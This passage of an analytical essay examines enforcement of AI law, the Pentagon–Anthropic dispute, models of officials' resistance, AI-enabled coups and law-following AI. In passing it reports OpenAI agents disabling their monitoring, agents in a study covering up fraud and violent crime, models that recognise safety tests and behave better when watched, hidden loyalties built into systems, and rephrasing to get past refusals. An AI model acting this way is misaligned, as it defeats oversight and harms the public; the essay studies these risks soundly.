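The same problem affects any judgment about SB 53, which has been in force for eleven months. Complaints and lawsuits are public, but developers' incident reports to the state are confidential, as are the summaries they must provide of risks from models they use internally. California's Office of Emergency Services will start publishing anonymised annual summaries of the incident reports in 2027. Until then, outsiders can hardly tell a developer that complies from one that hides its incidents.

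The published record also overrepresents companies that disclose their incidents. Bonta could cite OpenAI's agents disabling their monitoring because OpenAI had reported it. If rivals had similar incidents and didn't report them, OpenAI looks worse than they do because it was more open, and their lawyers have a reason to advise against disclosure.

AI developers have complied with some of their legal duties. Anthropic published a framework for SB 53 in December 2025, before the law required one, and both Anthropic and OpenAI posted their training-data summaries. These duties placed little burden on the companies, and almost anyone would have performed them.

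OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is a better test. In August 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the company said Astra had reached its critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it could put stronger controls in place. It said the new safeguards needed substantial engineering work and computing power, and had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that only wanted to look compliant would avoid slowing down its most valuable model in the middle of a race.

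It is unclear how much the law contributed to the pause. OpenAI's policy called for stronger safeguards at that threshold, and SB 53 gives a developer a legal reason to keep such promises. But the pause also came within weeks of the Hugging Face incident, when attorneys general were demanding answers and customers were wondering whose systems would be next. The only account of how much the pause hurt OpenAI is its own. Astra was on the market by early September, so the pause probably delayed its release only briefly.

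## What happens when the state has reasons not to enforce?

A developer can believe that the government is able to punish it and still break a rule, because it expects the government not to enforce the rule. The government may rely on the company's models, or want the company to beat its Chinese rivals. Officials may own its shares, accept its donations or hope to work for it one day. A government that chooses whom to punish can also use that power to reward its friends and frighten its critics.

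Even officials with no such ties have a reason to hold back. In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos, a former UNESCO official, describes policymakers reluctant to impose rules that might drive AI companies away, and recalls that press coverage of the 2025 AI summit in Paris centred on the investment France had secured. A minister who enforces a safety rule may lose a data centre to a neighbouring country within the year, and the people the rule protected will probably never know that it did.

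### Discretion and suspension

Every government leaves some breaches unpunished because it has too few inspectors and prosecutors to pursue them all. The American Food and Drug Administration, for example, sometimes announces "enforcement discretion", holding off on enforcing a new requirement until the industry can meet it. In a discussion on the law professor Steve Vladeck's website, one reader asked how this differs from a promise to leave a whole statute unenforced. The reply was that a temporary delay doesn't change the company's liability. The company is still breaking the law and knows the agency may change its mind.

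A blanket promise not to enforce a statute applies to everyone the statute covers and is not due to a shortage of staff. The state may also assure them that they owe nothing. English kings once claimed the power to suspend statutes in this way. James II used it, and the Bill of Rights of 1689 outlawed it. The American constitution requires the president to "take care that the laws be faithfully executed".

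Some cases are hard to classify as either temporary relief from a law or a suspension of it. In 2013 the Obama administration postponed a statutory requirement that large employers offer health insurance. The administration called the postponement transitional relief, while its critics called it a suspension.

### The TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed a law requiring app stores and hosting companies to stop serving the video app TikTok from January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. Congress feared that China could use ByteDance to collect Americans' data. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law two days before it took effect.

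A company could owe $5,000 for each user it helped to reach TikTok. The app had about 170 million American users, so the total penalty could be about $850 billion.

On January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok ban for 75 days. He extended the order in April, June and September. Executive Functions' *Trump's Continuing Illegal Refusal to Enforce the TikTok Ban* (2025) points out that the statute allowed only one extension, of at most 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced, with binding agreements in place.

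Despite the order, Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their app stores until February 13, reportedly because they worried about liability, according to Engadget's *Here are the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok*. They restored it after Attorney General Pam Bondi gave them written assurances. Bondi told Apple that it "has committed no violation of the Act", in a letter quoted in Techdirt's *Don’t Worry About That Pesky Law Congress Passed*. The legal site Lawfare reported that in some letters the Justice Department also said it was "irrevocably relinquishing" its claims against the companies.

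The administration's better argument is that the executive decides whom to sue. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce. Bondi also wrote that an abrupt shutdown would interfere with the president's authority over national security and foreign affairs. That concern had some basis, since the United States was negotiating with China over trade at the time.

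Critics answer that Congress had already weighed national security when it passed the law, and that allowing only one extension would be pointless if a president could grant as many as he liked. In *Kendall v. United States* (1838), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a duty to see the laws executed implies a power to forbid their execution. Executive Functions' *An Authority to License Illegal Conduct* calls Bondi's claim perhaps the broadest that any president or Justice Department has made. A news report quoted in The UnPopulist's *Trump Is Failing to Enforce Congress's Ban on TikTok* distinguishes choosing not to prosecute from claiming that companies broke no law even in theory. That distinction seems right, because discretion can explain why Bondi did not sue Apple but can't make a violation lawful.

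Hardly anyone could have argued this in court. Only the attorney general could enforce the law. A TikTok user worried about Chinese spying would have struggled to show a personal injury, and members of Congress would have faced the same standing objection that defeated earlier members' suits over Yugoslavia and Libya. A rival such as Meta, which competes with TikTok for advertising, might have shown an injury, but it would still have had to overcome the presumption in *Heckler* that courts can't review decisions not to enforce, and it would have had to oppose the president.

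The companies still took a risk, because the government generally has five years to sue for civil penalties. An administration that takes office in January 2029 could pursue them for what they did in 2025. Lawfare estimated the potential liability at nearly a trillion dollars and doubted that Trump's promises would bind a successor. The companies could argue that they relied on official advice, but Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn’t* notes that courts apply this defence narrowly, to unsophisticated people facing ambiguous statutes. Akamai, one of TikTok's service providers, warned investors that "there is no assurance that we will not be exposed to liability".

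Executive Functions' *Corporate Responsibility and Non-Enforcement of the TikTok Ban* suggests the companies were betting that any later administration would have higher political priorities than fighting them over a popular app. This was probably a good bet, since millions of voters liked TikTok and Schauer hypothesised that voters rarely punish illegal acts whose results they like.

In September 2025 Trump certified that a proposed deal was a "qualified divestiture", the kind of sale the law required, though Lawfare seriously doubted that it met the conditions. The deal closed in January 2026, a year and three days after the law took effect. A group led by Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX took control of a new American company. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law would treat the company as foreign-controlled. It also licensed its recommendation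 algorithm to the new company, although the law bars continued cooperation over how the algorithm operates. The administration says the new company retrains and controls the algorithm.

So the law did change ByteDance's behaviour, since ByteDance had previously said it had no plans to sell. Congress had written a rule with a deadline, but non-enforcement let Trump use it as a bargaining threat and decide the timing, the terms and the acceptable buyers. Meanwhile, the companies that kept TikTok running came to depend on his goodwill to avoid a ruinous fine. An AI statute that only one federal official can enforce would give a president the same power.

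### Keeping the states out

A US state can still act when the federal government does not. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, rests on state law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) treats the suit as a test of whether developers' safeguards are adequate.

Since December 2025 the Trump administration has been trying to limit states' power to regulate AI. An executive order that month told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with listed laws risked losing some federal broadband money. The order also called for a federal statute to override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for matters such as child safety.

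An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. That takes an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. SB 53 is still in force almost a year after the order. But a threat to sue or withhold money can still influence a legislature deciding whether to pass a new bill.

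The administration argues that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in their race with China and burden small ones most. These burdens are real, but a single national rule would be an improvement only if it contained enforceable requirements. Overriding state laws without replacing them does more damage than federal inaction, because it also stops everyone else from enforcing those laws.

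Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of AI models. A president would probably need a statute to create a licensing system anyway, so the president gives up little legal power by including this statement. Developers can use it as a sign of intent when they plan a release, but a later order could withdraw it.

Developers also try to write the federal rules themselves. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Model evaluators would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite this wording, which it called "not precise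 enough".

Requiring the government to go to court before blocking a model would slow down a careful regulator who had found a dangerous model but could not yet prove that disaster was imminent. It would also stop a president from blocking a company's model out of spite. Anthropic had reason to consider the second possibility, because the government had tried that year to drive it out of all federal business.

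### The Pentagon and Anthropic

American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (N.D. Cal. 2026). (The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. With those limits in place, the Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

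That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. It thought that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated how much surveillance AI makes possible.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits.

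Amodei publicly refused on Anthropic's behalf on the 26th. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon would keep using Claude for up to six months while it found a replacement.

The Pentagon said it was worried about control, because a commander who relies on a model during an operation needs to know that it will perform. Anthropic trains values and refusals into Claude, and the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) notes that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. An Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking with a software vendor. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei,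 wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war.

Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, says that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but the military faces real uncertainty when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. This is partly an argument about the rule of law, since Congress and elected officials, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. But a contract for "all lawful uses" limits the user only as far as the law does, so someone who doubts that the law restrains the government will also want the limits written elsewhere.

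### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because Hegseth had relied on two statutes. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked all the measures before her on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. In Washington, the federal appeals court refused in April to suspend the designation under the other statute. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judges managing military technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25, the appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon.

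Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. By then the government had largely abandoned the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model, since the company had shown that it could not view, change or shut down Claude on military systems. The refusals Michael described had occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the military operation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth formally declared the company an unacceptable risk, Michael emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on a new contract.

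The D.C. Circuit accepted a different version of the worry, that Anthropic might build unwanted limits into Claude before delivering it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" this (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The court also held that the Pentagon had given Anthropic prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards.

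The disagreement comes partly from the statutes. The one before Lin covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage a system, while the one before the Washington court covers "any person" who might do so or otherwise manipulate a product. An American company with firm opinions fits the second definition more easily. Judge Karen Henderson, in dissent, thought that even the second statute did not authorise the exclusion. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress had explained which threats it meant.

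The statutes don't account for the judges' other disagreement, which was about free speech. According to Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), the majority reasoned that the refusal to sign must have caused the exclusion, because the Pentagon had kept doing business with Anthropic even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. Lin answered a similar argument by pointing out that the two limits had also been in place for two years, during which the Pentagon praised the company. The change came in February, when Anthropic publicly refused a direct demand, so the timeline alone can't separate the effect of the refusal from that of the publicity.

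The breadth of the punishment is better evidence. If the Pentagon merely distrusted Claude, it had no need to forbid a company that sews uniforms from using Claude for bookkeeping. This supports Lin's view of the sweeping measures, but it is weaker evidence about the narrower exclusion in Washington, because any buyer may drop a supplier over a contract term.

The rulings leave Anthropic partly protected. Huamani reports that the Pentagon may keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in Defense Department work. Lin's ruling blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic. Axios expected the government to appeal that ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

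Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the Washington case, and the court had not decided by November 20. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are not many, but the court also agreed in June to rehear the dispute over the deportation flights.

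### How far the courts protected the company

Anthropic won an injunction seventeen days after it sued. The government obeyed it for more than five months and never asked for an emergency stay, a better record than it has on immigration orders. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, read Judge Lin's August decision as a warning to officials who make flimsy security claims against businesses and attack those businesses on social media.

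Much of the harm came before any judge could act. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express doubts about working with it, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it several billion dollars in 2026, thousands of times the maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53. The government threatened these measures because Anthropic refused to remove two safety restrictions.

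Anthropic could afford to litigate in two courts. A start-up that depended on one federal contract might have accepted the Pentagon's demands in February or closed before August. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic, in its petition for a rehearing, warns that companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A judge can cancel a ban but can't do much for a company that quietly gives in because it saw another company punished.

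Anthropic's usefulness probably helped too. In April 2026 it offered agencies access to Mythos, a new model with exceptional hacking ability, to help secure important software. Senior White House officials were soon discussing collaboration with the company, while government lawyers argued that it could not be trusted.

### Allies, opponents and customers

Becker's formula, in which a company weighs its gain G against the expected penalty p × F, assumes that the company escapes punishment by obeying. If a government also punishes companies that obey, because it dislikes them, then only the difference between the two risks deters. The company breaks the rule when

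G > (p − q) × F

where q is the chance of punishment if it obeys. The table applies invented probabilities to the $900 million penalty used earlier.

| Government's attitude | p | q | Largest gain that the penalty deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | 2% | 0% | $18 million |
| Even-handed | 40% | 2% | $342 million |
| Opponent | 60% | 55% | $45 million |

The developer that could make $50 million by skipping a month of tests would skip them whether the government was friendly or hostile. It would expect a friendly government to let it get away with this. If the government was hostile, the developer would expect trouble whatever it did, and would do better to put its effort into lawyers or making peace with the president. Lin read one of the government's filings as conceding that Anthropic could not have escaped the measures just by accepting the Pentagon's terms. If so, the threat gave Anthropic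 little reason to accept them.

Courts that protect companies from arbitrary punishment make safety rules work better because they lower q, the chance that a company is punished even if it complies. A developer's court victory over the government therefore doesn't always weaken regulation. Courts can do much less about a low p, the chance that a violator is punished, because they generally can't make an official sue. A violation by an official's ally may go unpunished until an enforcer who isn't allied with the company decides to pursue it.

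A government can also influence a developer by buying from it. Ramos notes that public procurement accounts for roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries, and suggests that governments use contracts to demand safety testing and exclude companies that refuse. Contracts can impose such terms quickly and without a new statute. But the Pentagon used the same power to demand fewer restrictions, and a department that wants the newest model next month will be reluctant to let a safety framework delay it.

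The customer's power also depends on whether it can buy from someone else. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The Pentagon still gave itself 180 days to remove the products of a company it had called a threat to national security. If Anthropic had been the only supplier, the Pentagon could have excluded it only by doing without such products.

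## Does law still bind when AI carries out the orders?

The Pentagon objected that Claude sometimes refused government users' requests. Government employees have always been able to refuse orders too, or to carry them out slowly and badly, and rulers have had to allow for that. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision, could take over much of this work. A ruler who wanted something unlawful done would then depend less on soldiers and clerks who might object.

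### Officials who drag their feet

Dragu and Polborn, in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, model a government with one ruler and many officials. The ruler chooses a lawful or unlawful policy, and each official then decides how hard to work to carry it out. The ruler depends on that effort. For example, an order to fire on a peaceful crowd achieves nothing if the soldiers stay in their barracks.

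Officials get some benefit from doing their jobs well, whatever the policy. If the policy is unlawful, each of them also faces an expected cost of

T × K(e)

where e is the official's effort, K(e) is the punishment, which rises with effort, and T is the chance of suffering it. T combines the chance that the ruler will lose power with the chance that someone will then hold the official to account. The punishment may be prison or the end of a career. Greece prosecuted soldiers and police officers within two years of its return to democracy in 1974. Courts in Chile and Argentina began convicting hundreds of officials more than twenty years after their dictatorships ended.

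An official carrying out an unlawful policy stops working harder when a little more effort would add as much to his expected punishment as to his benefits from the job. Lawful policies carry no punishment, so officials always put more effort into them. The ruler anticipates this, and may prefer a lawful policy done well to an unlawful one that he likes better but that his officials would do badly.

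A powerful actor will obey a law that forbids what he wants most if it still allows something fairly close. If the law forbids almost everything he wants, he will break it and put up with poor work.

In Weingast's account, citizens must coordinate to resist now, whereas these officials need only suspect that the government will change one day. Rulers can try to counter this by keeping unlawful policies secret, or by appointing relatives and others who would fall with the regime anyway. Gaddafi kept Libya's regular army weak and his private one well trained. An amnesty for junior officials also lowers T, so Dragu and Polborn lean towards punishing subordinates even when their leaders escape, though they accept that this can seem unfair.

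### Why the same law can hold or fail

Officials who work hard at unlawful repression help keep the ruler in power, which makes their own punishment less likely. Each official therefore has to guess what the others will do. She can safely work hard if she expects them to, but if she expects them to hold back, she is safer doing the same, because the ruler may well fall and she could then be punished.

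In Dragu and Polborn's numerical example, officials put an effort of 2 into carrying out a lawful policy. For an unlawful policy, their effort is either 0.592 or 1.876, and both outcomes are stable. By their formula, an official's chance of punishment is about 84% at the lower effort and 3% at the higher, although the law, the penalties and the officials are the same. The ruler will accept a legal limit up to 1.41 units short of his ideal policy if he expects the lower effort, but only 0.12 units short if he expects the higher. In this example, nearly all of the law's power to constrain him depends on what the officials expect of one another.

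Well-known law can affect those expectations. If every soldier knows that torture is illegal and that the others know it too, each has some reason to think that the others will hold back. During the Arab uprisings of 2011, rulers fell in Tunisia and Egypt, where soldiers did not use force against the crowds, and stayed in power longer in Bahrain and Syria, where soldiers did. These cases fit the model, but soldiers may also have acted out of sympathy or loyalty, and we can't distinguish those motives from fear of a future court by the outcomes alone.

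Officials can also restrain a ruler who breaks the law. Suppose the legal limit is 1.8, the ruler wants 3, and officials will work hard on an unlawful policy only if it goes no further than 2. In this example, the ruler chooses 2, breaking the law but giving up most of what he wanted to do beyond the limit.

### An illustration with automated officials

This example uses invented numbers and holds T fixed for simplicity. Officials give effort 1 to a lawful policy and 0.5 to an unlawful one. At full effort, the lawful policy is worth 1 to the ruler and the unlawful one 1.5. But because officials give the unlawful policy only half their effort, it yields 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, less than the 1 he gets from the lawful policy, so he obeys the law.

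Now suppose that AI does a share a of the work, at full effort whatever the policy. The unlawful policy then yields

1.5 × (0.5 + 0.5a)

which is more than 1 once a exceeds 1/3. The ruler starts breaking the law after automating just over a third of the work, even though the remaining officials are as reluctant as before.

Even if all the remaining officials were brave enough to refuse any unlawful work, the ruler would still break the law once AI did more than two-thirds of that work.

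Holding T fixed probably makes automation look less dangerous than it is, because AI that works hard for the ruler also helps keep him in power. Dragu and Polborn did not consider AI, but if it does an eighth of the work in their example, at the full effort of 2, the outcome in which officials drag their feet disappears. Officials can no longer count on the ruler's fall, so they work almost as hard on an unlawful policy as on a lawful one. The exact share depends on the numbers chosen, but in any case automating some jobs makes it riskier for officials in the others to resist.

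The illustration also assumes that the ruler can add AI's work to people's work, but some policies fail if any step is missing. If a person has to unlock the armoury, one refusal can stop the operation, however much of the rest is automatic. Which jobs people keep may therefore matter more than how many they keep.

### Companies with fewer witnesses

A company also depends on people to carry out its decisions. Engineers who learn that their employer plans to skip a required safety test can refuse to help, work slowly, leak the plan or resign. Skilled staff can find other jobs, so they risk less by refusing than a soldier does.

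Leaking differs from foot-dragging because one person can be enough to expose a breach. Suppose that each employee who knows about a breach has a 1% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people know, the chance is just under 10%. The company is then much less likely to be caught, even though it hasn't threatened anyone.

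In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors use the term "AI henchmen" for agents that serve their principal, the person or organisation they work for, and break the law whenever doing so benefits the principal. Such an agent would obey many laws, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit. But it would face no prison sentence, so it couldn't testify against its principal in exchange for a shorter one, and the principal could erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from the principal, who could then honestly deny knowing about them.

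Automation can also help investigators. Agents may leave detailed logs of what they did and who instructed them, whereas a conversation in a corridor leaves no record. Automation could make a breach easier or harder to prove, depending on whether the company has to keep those logs and whether anyone outside can read them.

### Seizing power with AI

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, applies similar reasoning to the overthrow of governments. Coups have always needed the cooperation of many people, but the paper describes three ways a small group might use AI to do without it. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI that is loyal to him personally. Someone inside an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into systems that the army or civil service later adopts. Or a few people could keep for themselves an AI far better than anyone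 else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

This is a forecast, and it depends on AI doing most of the work of an army or a state. One objection is that AI needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and the people who supply these could stop it by refusing to work. But an electrician at a data centre can't easily tell what the machines are doing, and by the time a coup is public it may be dangerous to switch them off. The objection is much more convincing if the coup takes months than if it takes a weekend.

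Courts, opposition parties and competing companies could also use AI to detect a plot or defend themselves. This should help as long as several developers have models of roughly equal strength. It would help less if one developer's models became much stronger than the others', or if a president who already commanded the army also took control of the developers.

Responding to *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter on the forum LessWrong points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend, could then take power for itself. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one would endanger everyone else too.

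### Agents designed to refuse

O'Keefe and his co-authors propose law-following AI as a remedy. A law-following agent works loyally for its principal but refuses unlawful orders and won't use unlawful means to carry out lawful ones. Asked to win a contract, it would write the bid but not bribe the buyer.

If the AI in the illustration refused all unlawful work, automation would make the unlawful policy less attractive rather than more. The policy would yield only what the remaining people contributed, 0.75 × (1 − a), which would shrink as AI took over more jobs. At full automation it would yield nothing, and the ruler would have to obey the law.

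*Law-Following AI* gives priority to constitutional law, the central parts of criminal law and basic tort law, which covers harms such as negligence, rather than asking agents to obey every law perfectly. It would treat an AI agent as a "legal actor", which has legal duties but not necessarily any rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, compares this status to a category in Spanish law for entities without legal personality. Some people doubt that a machine can have the intent that many offences require, but courts already infer a person's intent from outward conduct and could do the same for an agent.

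The proposal is aimed mainly at governments, because fear of personal punishment does a lot to restrain officials, and an AI agent has no such fear. In one of the article's examples, a prison warden punishes a disrespectful prisoner by forging a doctor's note to stop his medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden under a federal civil rights statute. If the warden were an AI, the prisoner would have nobody to sue, because the AI would not be a "person" under that statute, the state would be immune, and the medical staff would have believed the note was real.

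A legislature could close that gap by letting prisoners sue the state, and the article suggests something similar for the federal government. But damages would not restore the prisoner's sight. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) therefore argues that the government should verify that agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them government powers.

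Governments could also keep people in the jobs where a refusal matters most. *Law-Following AI* considers this option seriously but finds it unlikely that a broad ban on government AI would last, because agents could improve public services and rival countries would use them. It adds that officials may eventually need trusted AI to monitor private companies' systems. A narrower rule that reserved certain decisions for people, such as whether to use force against a crowd, would avoid most of these difficulties.

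Kolt and colleagues treat the idea as part of a wider field they call legal alignment. They want developers to train AI to obey legal rules, and also to draw on the methods judges use to interpret unclear texts and on structures such as agency law, under which an agent must sometimes ask what the principal wants. They describe legal compliance as a "lower bound", because an agent can do great harm without breaking any law. They also insist that it is no substitute for regulating the companies.

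### Whose reading of the law?

An AI agent that obeys the law has to decide what the law is. This is hardest when the agent works for the government, because the president can issue interpretations that bind the whole executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. Attorney General Bondi told Apple that it had not violated the TikTok statute. If the government's AI agents had to accept such statements, the president could get them to treat almost any order as lawful by publishing a memo, but if they could reject them, software would be overruling an elected president on a question of law. O'Keefe and his co-authors raise this problem but don't solve it.

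They lean towards having agents predict how a court would rule. An agent should not conclude that an act is lawful because the judge takes bribes, the evidence could disappear or the president would grant a pardon, so the prediction would have to exclude such factors. Even a well-designed prediction gives no answer when the question is unlikely to reach a court. For example, American judges have generally refused to decide whether a president may start hostilities without Congress, and an order to do so is exactly the kind where an agent's refusal would matter.

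Courts would also gain a new kind of power, because a ruling by one district judge could change the behaviour of every law-following agent in the country at once, even if the ruling was mistaken. *Law-Following AI* suggests sending such cases to panels of randomly chosen judges. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) similarly worries that legal doctrine could become centralised, brittle and easier for the agents themselves to shape.

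Disputed law creates a dilemma for designers of AI agents. An agent that refused every doubtful order would turn down a lot of lawful work, and customers would look for a more permissive product. If it accepted any arguable reading of the law, it would be easy to misuse, because good lawyers can find an argument for most things and language models can find loopholes by themselves. An agent that strictly followed the wording of statutes would have helped set up the orphan subsidiaries that kept British companies' debts off their books. An agent that considered the statute's purpose might have refused, but it would have needed more discretion.

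An AI agent should probably tolerate less doubt about whether an order is legal when no one can undo the result. It could claim a questionable tax deduction, since the tax office can reclaim the money with interest. It should not put someone on a plane to a foreign prison while a judge is still considering the case.

Agents also work across borders. Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the servers are, where the developer or user is based, and where the affected people live. If a journalist in a dictatorship asks an agent to publish a banned article, whether the agent helps depends on which place's law it follows. Supporters of aligning AI with law prefer this to aligning it with a company's own values because elected legislatures make the law. That argument doesn't apply to a dictator's decrees, and an agent that followed them faithfully would give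 him the obedience he wants from his officials.

### Do current models refuse?

Lack of legal knowledge is no longer the main obstacle to AI following the law, though a model that can pass an exam on fraud can still commit fraud. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-3.5's best grade was a B when researchers gave it law school exams in 2022, while OpenAI's o3 received several A+ grades in 2025.

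Hernandez Delgado reports a test in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts seeking violations of humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict. Most models refused more than 90% of the time. In the illustration, a ruler with full automation gains from breaking the law only if AI completes more than two-thirds of the unlawful work. A 90% refusal rate would therefore be more than enough to stop him.

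A refusal by an AI is a weaker check than a refusal by a person. An officer who refuses an order remembers it and may tell others, while someone using a model can start a new conversation and try again in different words. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of 22 attempts succeeded would be about 90%. Real attempts are not independent, but Hernandez Delgado also considers AI refusals fragile.

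Openly criminal requests are also the easy case. *EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tests agents with harmless requests that they can carry out either lawfully or unlawfully, in areas such as data protection, discrimination and scientific integrity. This is closer to ordinary office work, where a manager asks for a result and doesn't mention the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) tested agents against American copyright law and found that they tended to prioritize doing the task well over staying within legal limits.

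Developers have paid more attention to whether agents are loyal than to whether they obey the law. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) points out that earlier experiments by Anthropic, and by Apollo Research with OpenAI, mostly examined whether an agent would betray the company it worked for. Two of the Apollo and OpenAI tests checked whether an agent would secretly report illegal activity to the authorities, but the researchers did not specify what it should do. The 2026 paper put company goals in conflict with the law and found agents that covered up fraud and violent crime. A company that trained its agents only to pass the earlier tests could end up with agents loyal enough to help it break the law.

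O'Keefe and his co-authors ask only that an AI agent refuse to take part in a crime, not that it report the crime. Refusal alone would leave the company free to find another way to commit it, and gives up the deterrent effect of human whistleblowers. But it is the more cautious choice, because an agent that contacts the police on its own could be wrong about the facts or the law, and customers would be reluctant to trust it with anything confidential.

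### Whoever controls the training

The people who train a model can also remove its limits. A ruler whose officials refuse orders has to replace them one at a time, and the dismissals attract attention, but if an AI model refuses, a new version could replace every copy overnight. Anyone who can download a model's weights can also retrain it without asking the developer.

Law-following AI can't restrain someone who controls its training unless somebody else can check the trained model. When Anthropic refused to drop its two limits on Claude, the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. If the law had required the same limits of every model sold to the government, changing suppliers would not have removed them, though the government could still have ignored that law.

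Testing agents before the government uses them would help only if the testers were independent and examined the version that officials would run. They would also have to account for models that behave better when watched, since Kolt and colleagues note that some systems recognise a safety test.

Law-following AI still has an advantage over relying on human conscience at the last minute. A soldier who receives an unlawful order has to decide quickly, often alone and afraid. Engineers and legislators can settle the limits of an AI system months earlier, in writing, when nobody yet knows which ruler the limits will inconvenience. A ruler who later wants the limits removed has to ask people to remove them, and those people can refuse or leak the request. The human check therefore moves from soldiers to the much smaller group who train, test and approve the model. That group would need strong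 protection, because so much would depend on it.

### When nobody can break a bad law

An AI that never broke the law could also keep unjust laws in place. Günther (2026), in *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance*, argues that people are responsible for following rules partly because they are free not to. He fears that if machines make disobedience impossible, people will lose the habit of judging whether a rule is right. He quotes Mulligan (2008), who argues that perfect enforcement would reduce "society's ability to gain the momentum needed" to change unjust laws.

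In 2004, for example, San Francisco's mayor ordered clerks to issue marriage licences to same-sex couples, and they issued thousands that state law did not allow. The California Supreme Court declared the marriages void, but the litigation that followed led the same court to strike down the state's ban on same-sex marriage in 2008. An AI licensing system that followed the law would have refused to issue those licences.

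Law-following AI limits only what machines will do, so the mayor could still have married people with pen and paper. But the difference between restricting machines and restricting people shrinks as people come to need AI for everyday tasks. A protester whose agents refused to print leaflets, book buses or raise money would find it harder to organise an unlawful march. Another danger is that automatic obedience could give rarely enforced rules effects the legislature never intended, as O'Keefe and colleagues observe about traffic and privacy law.

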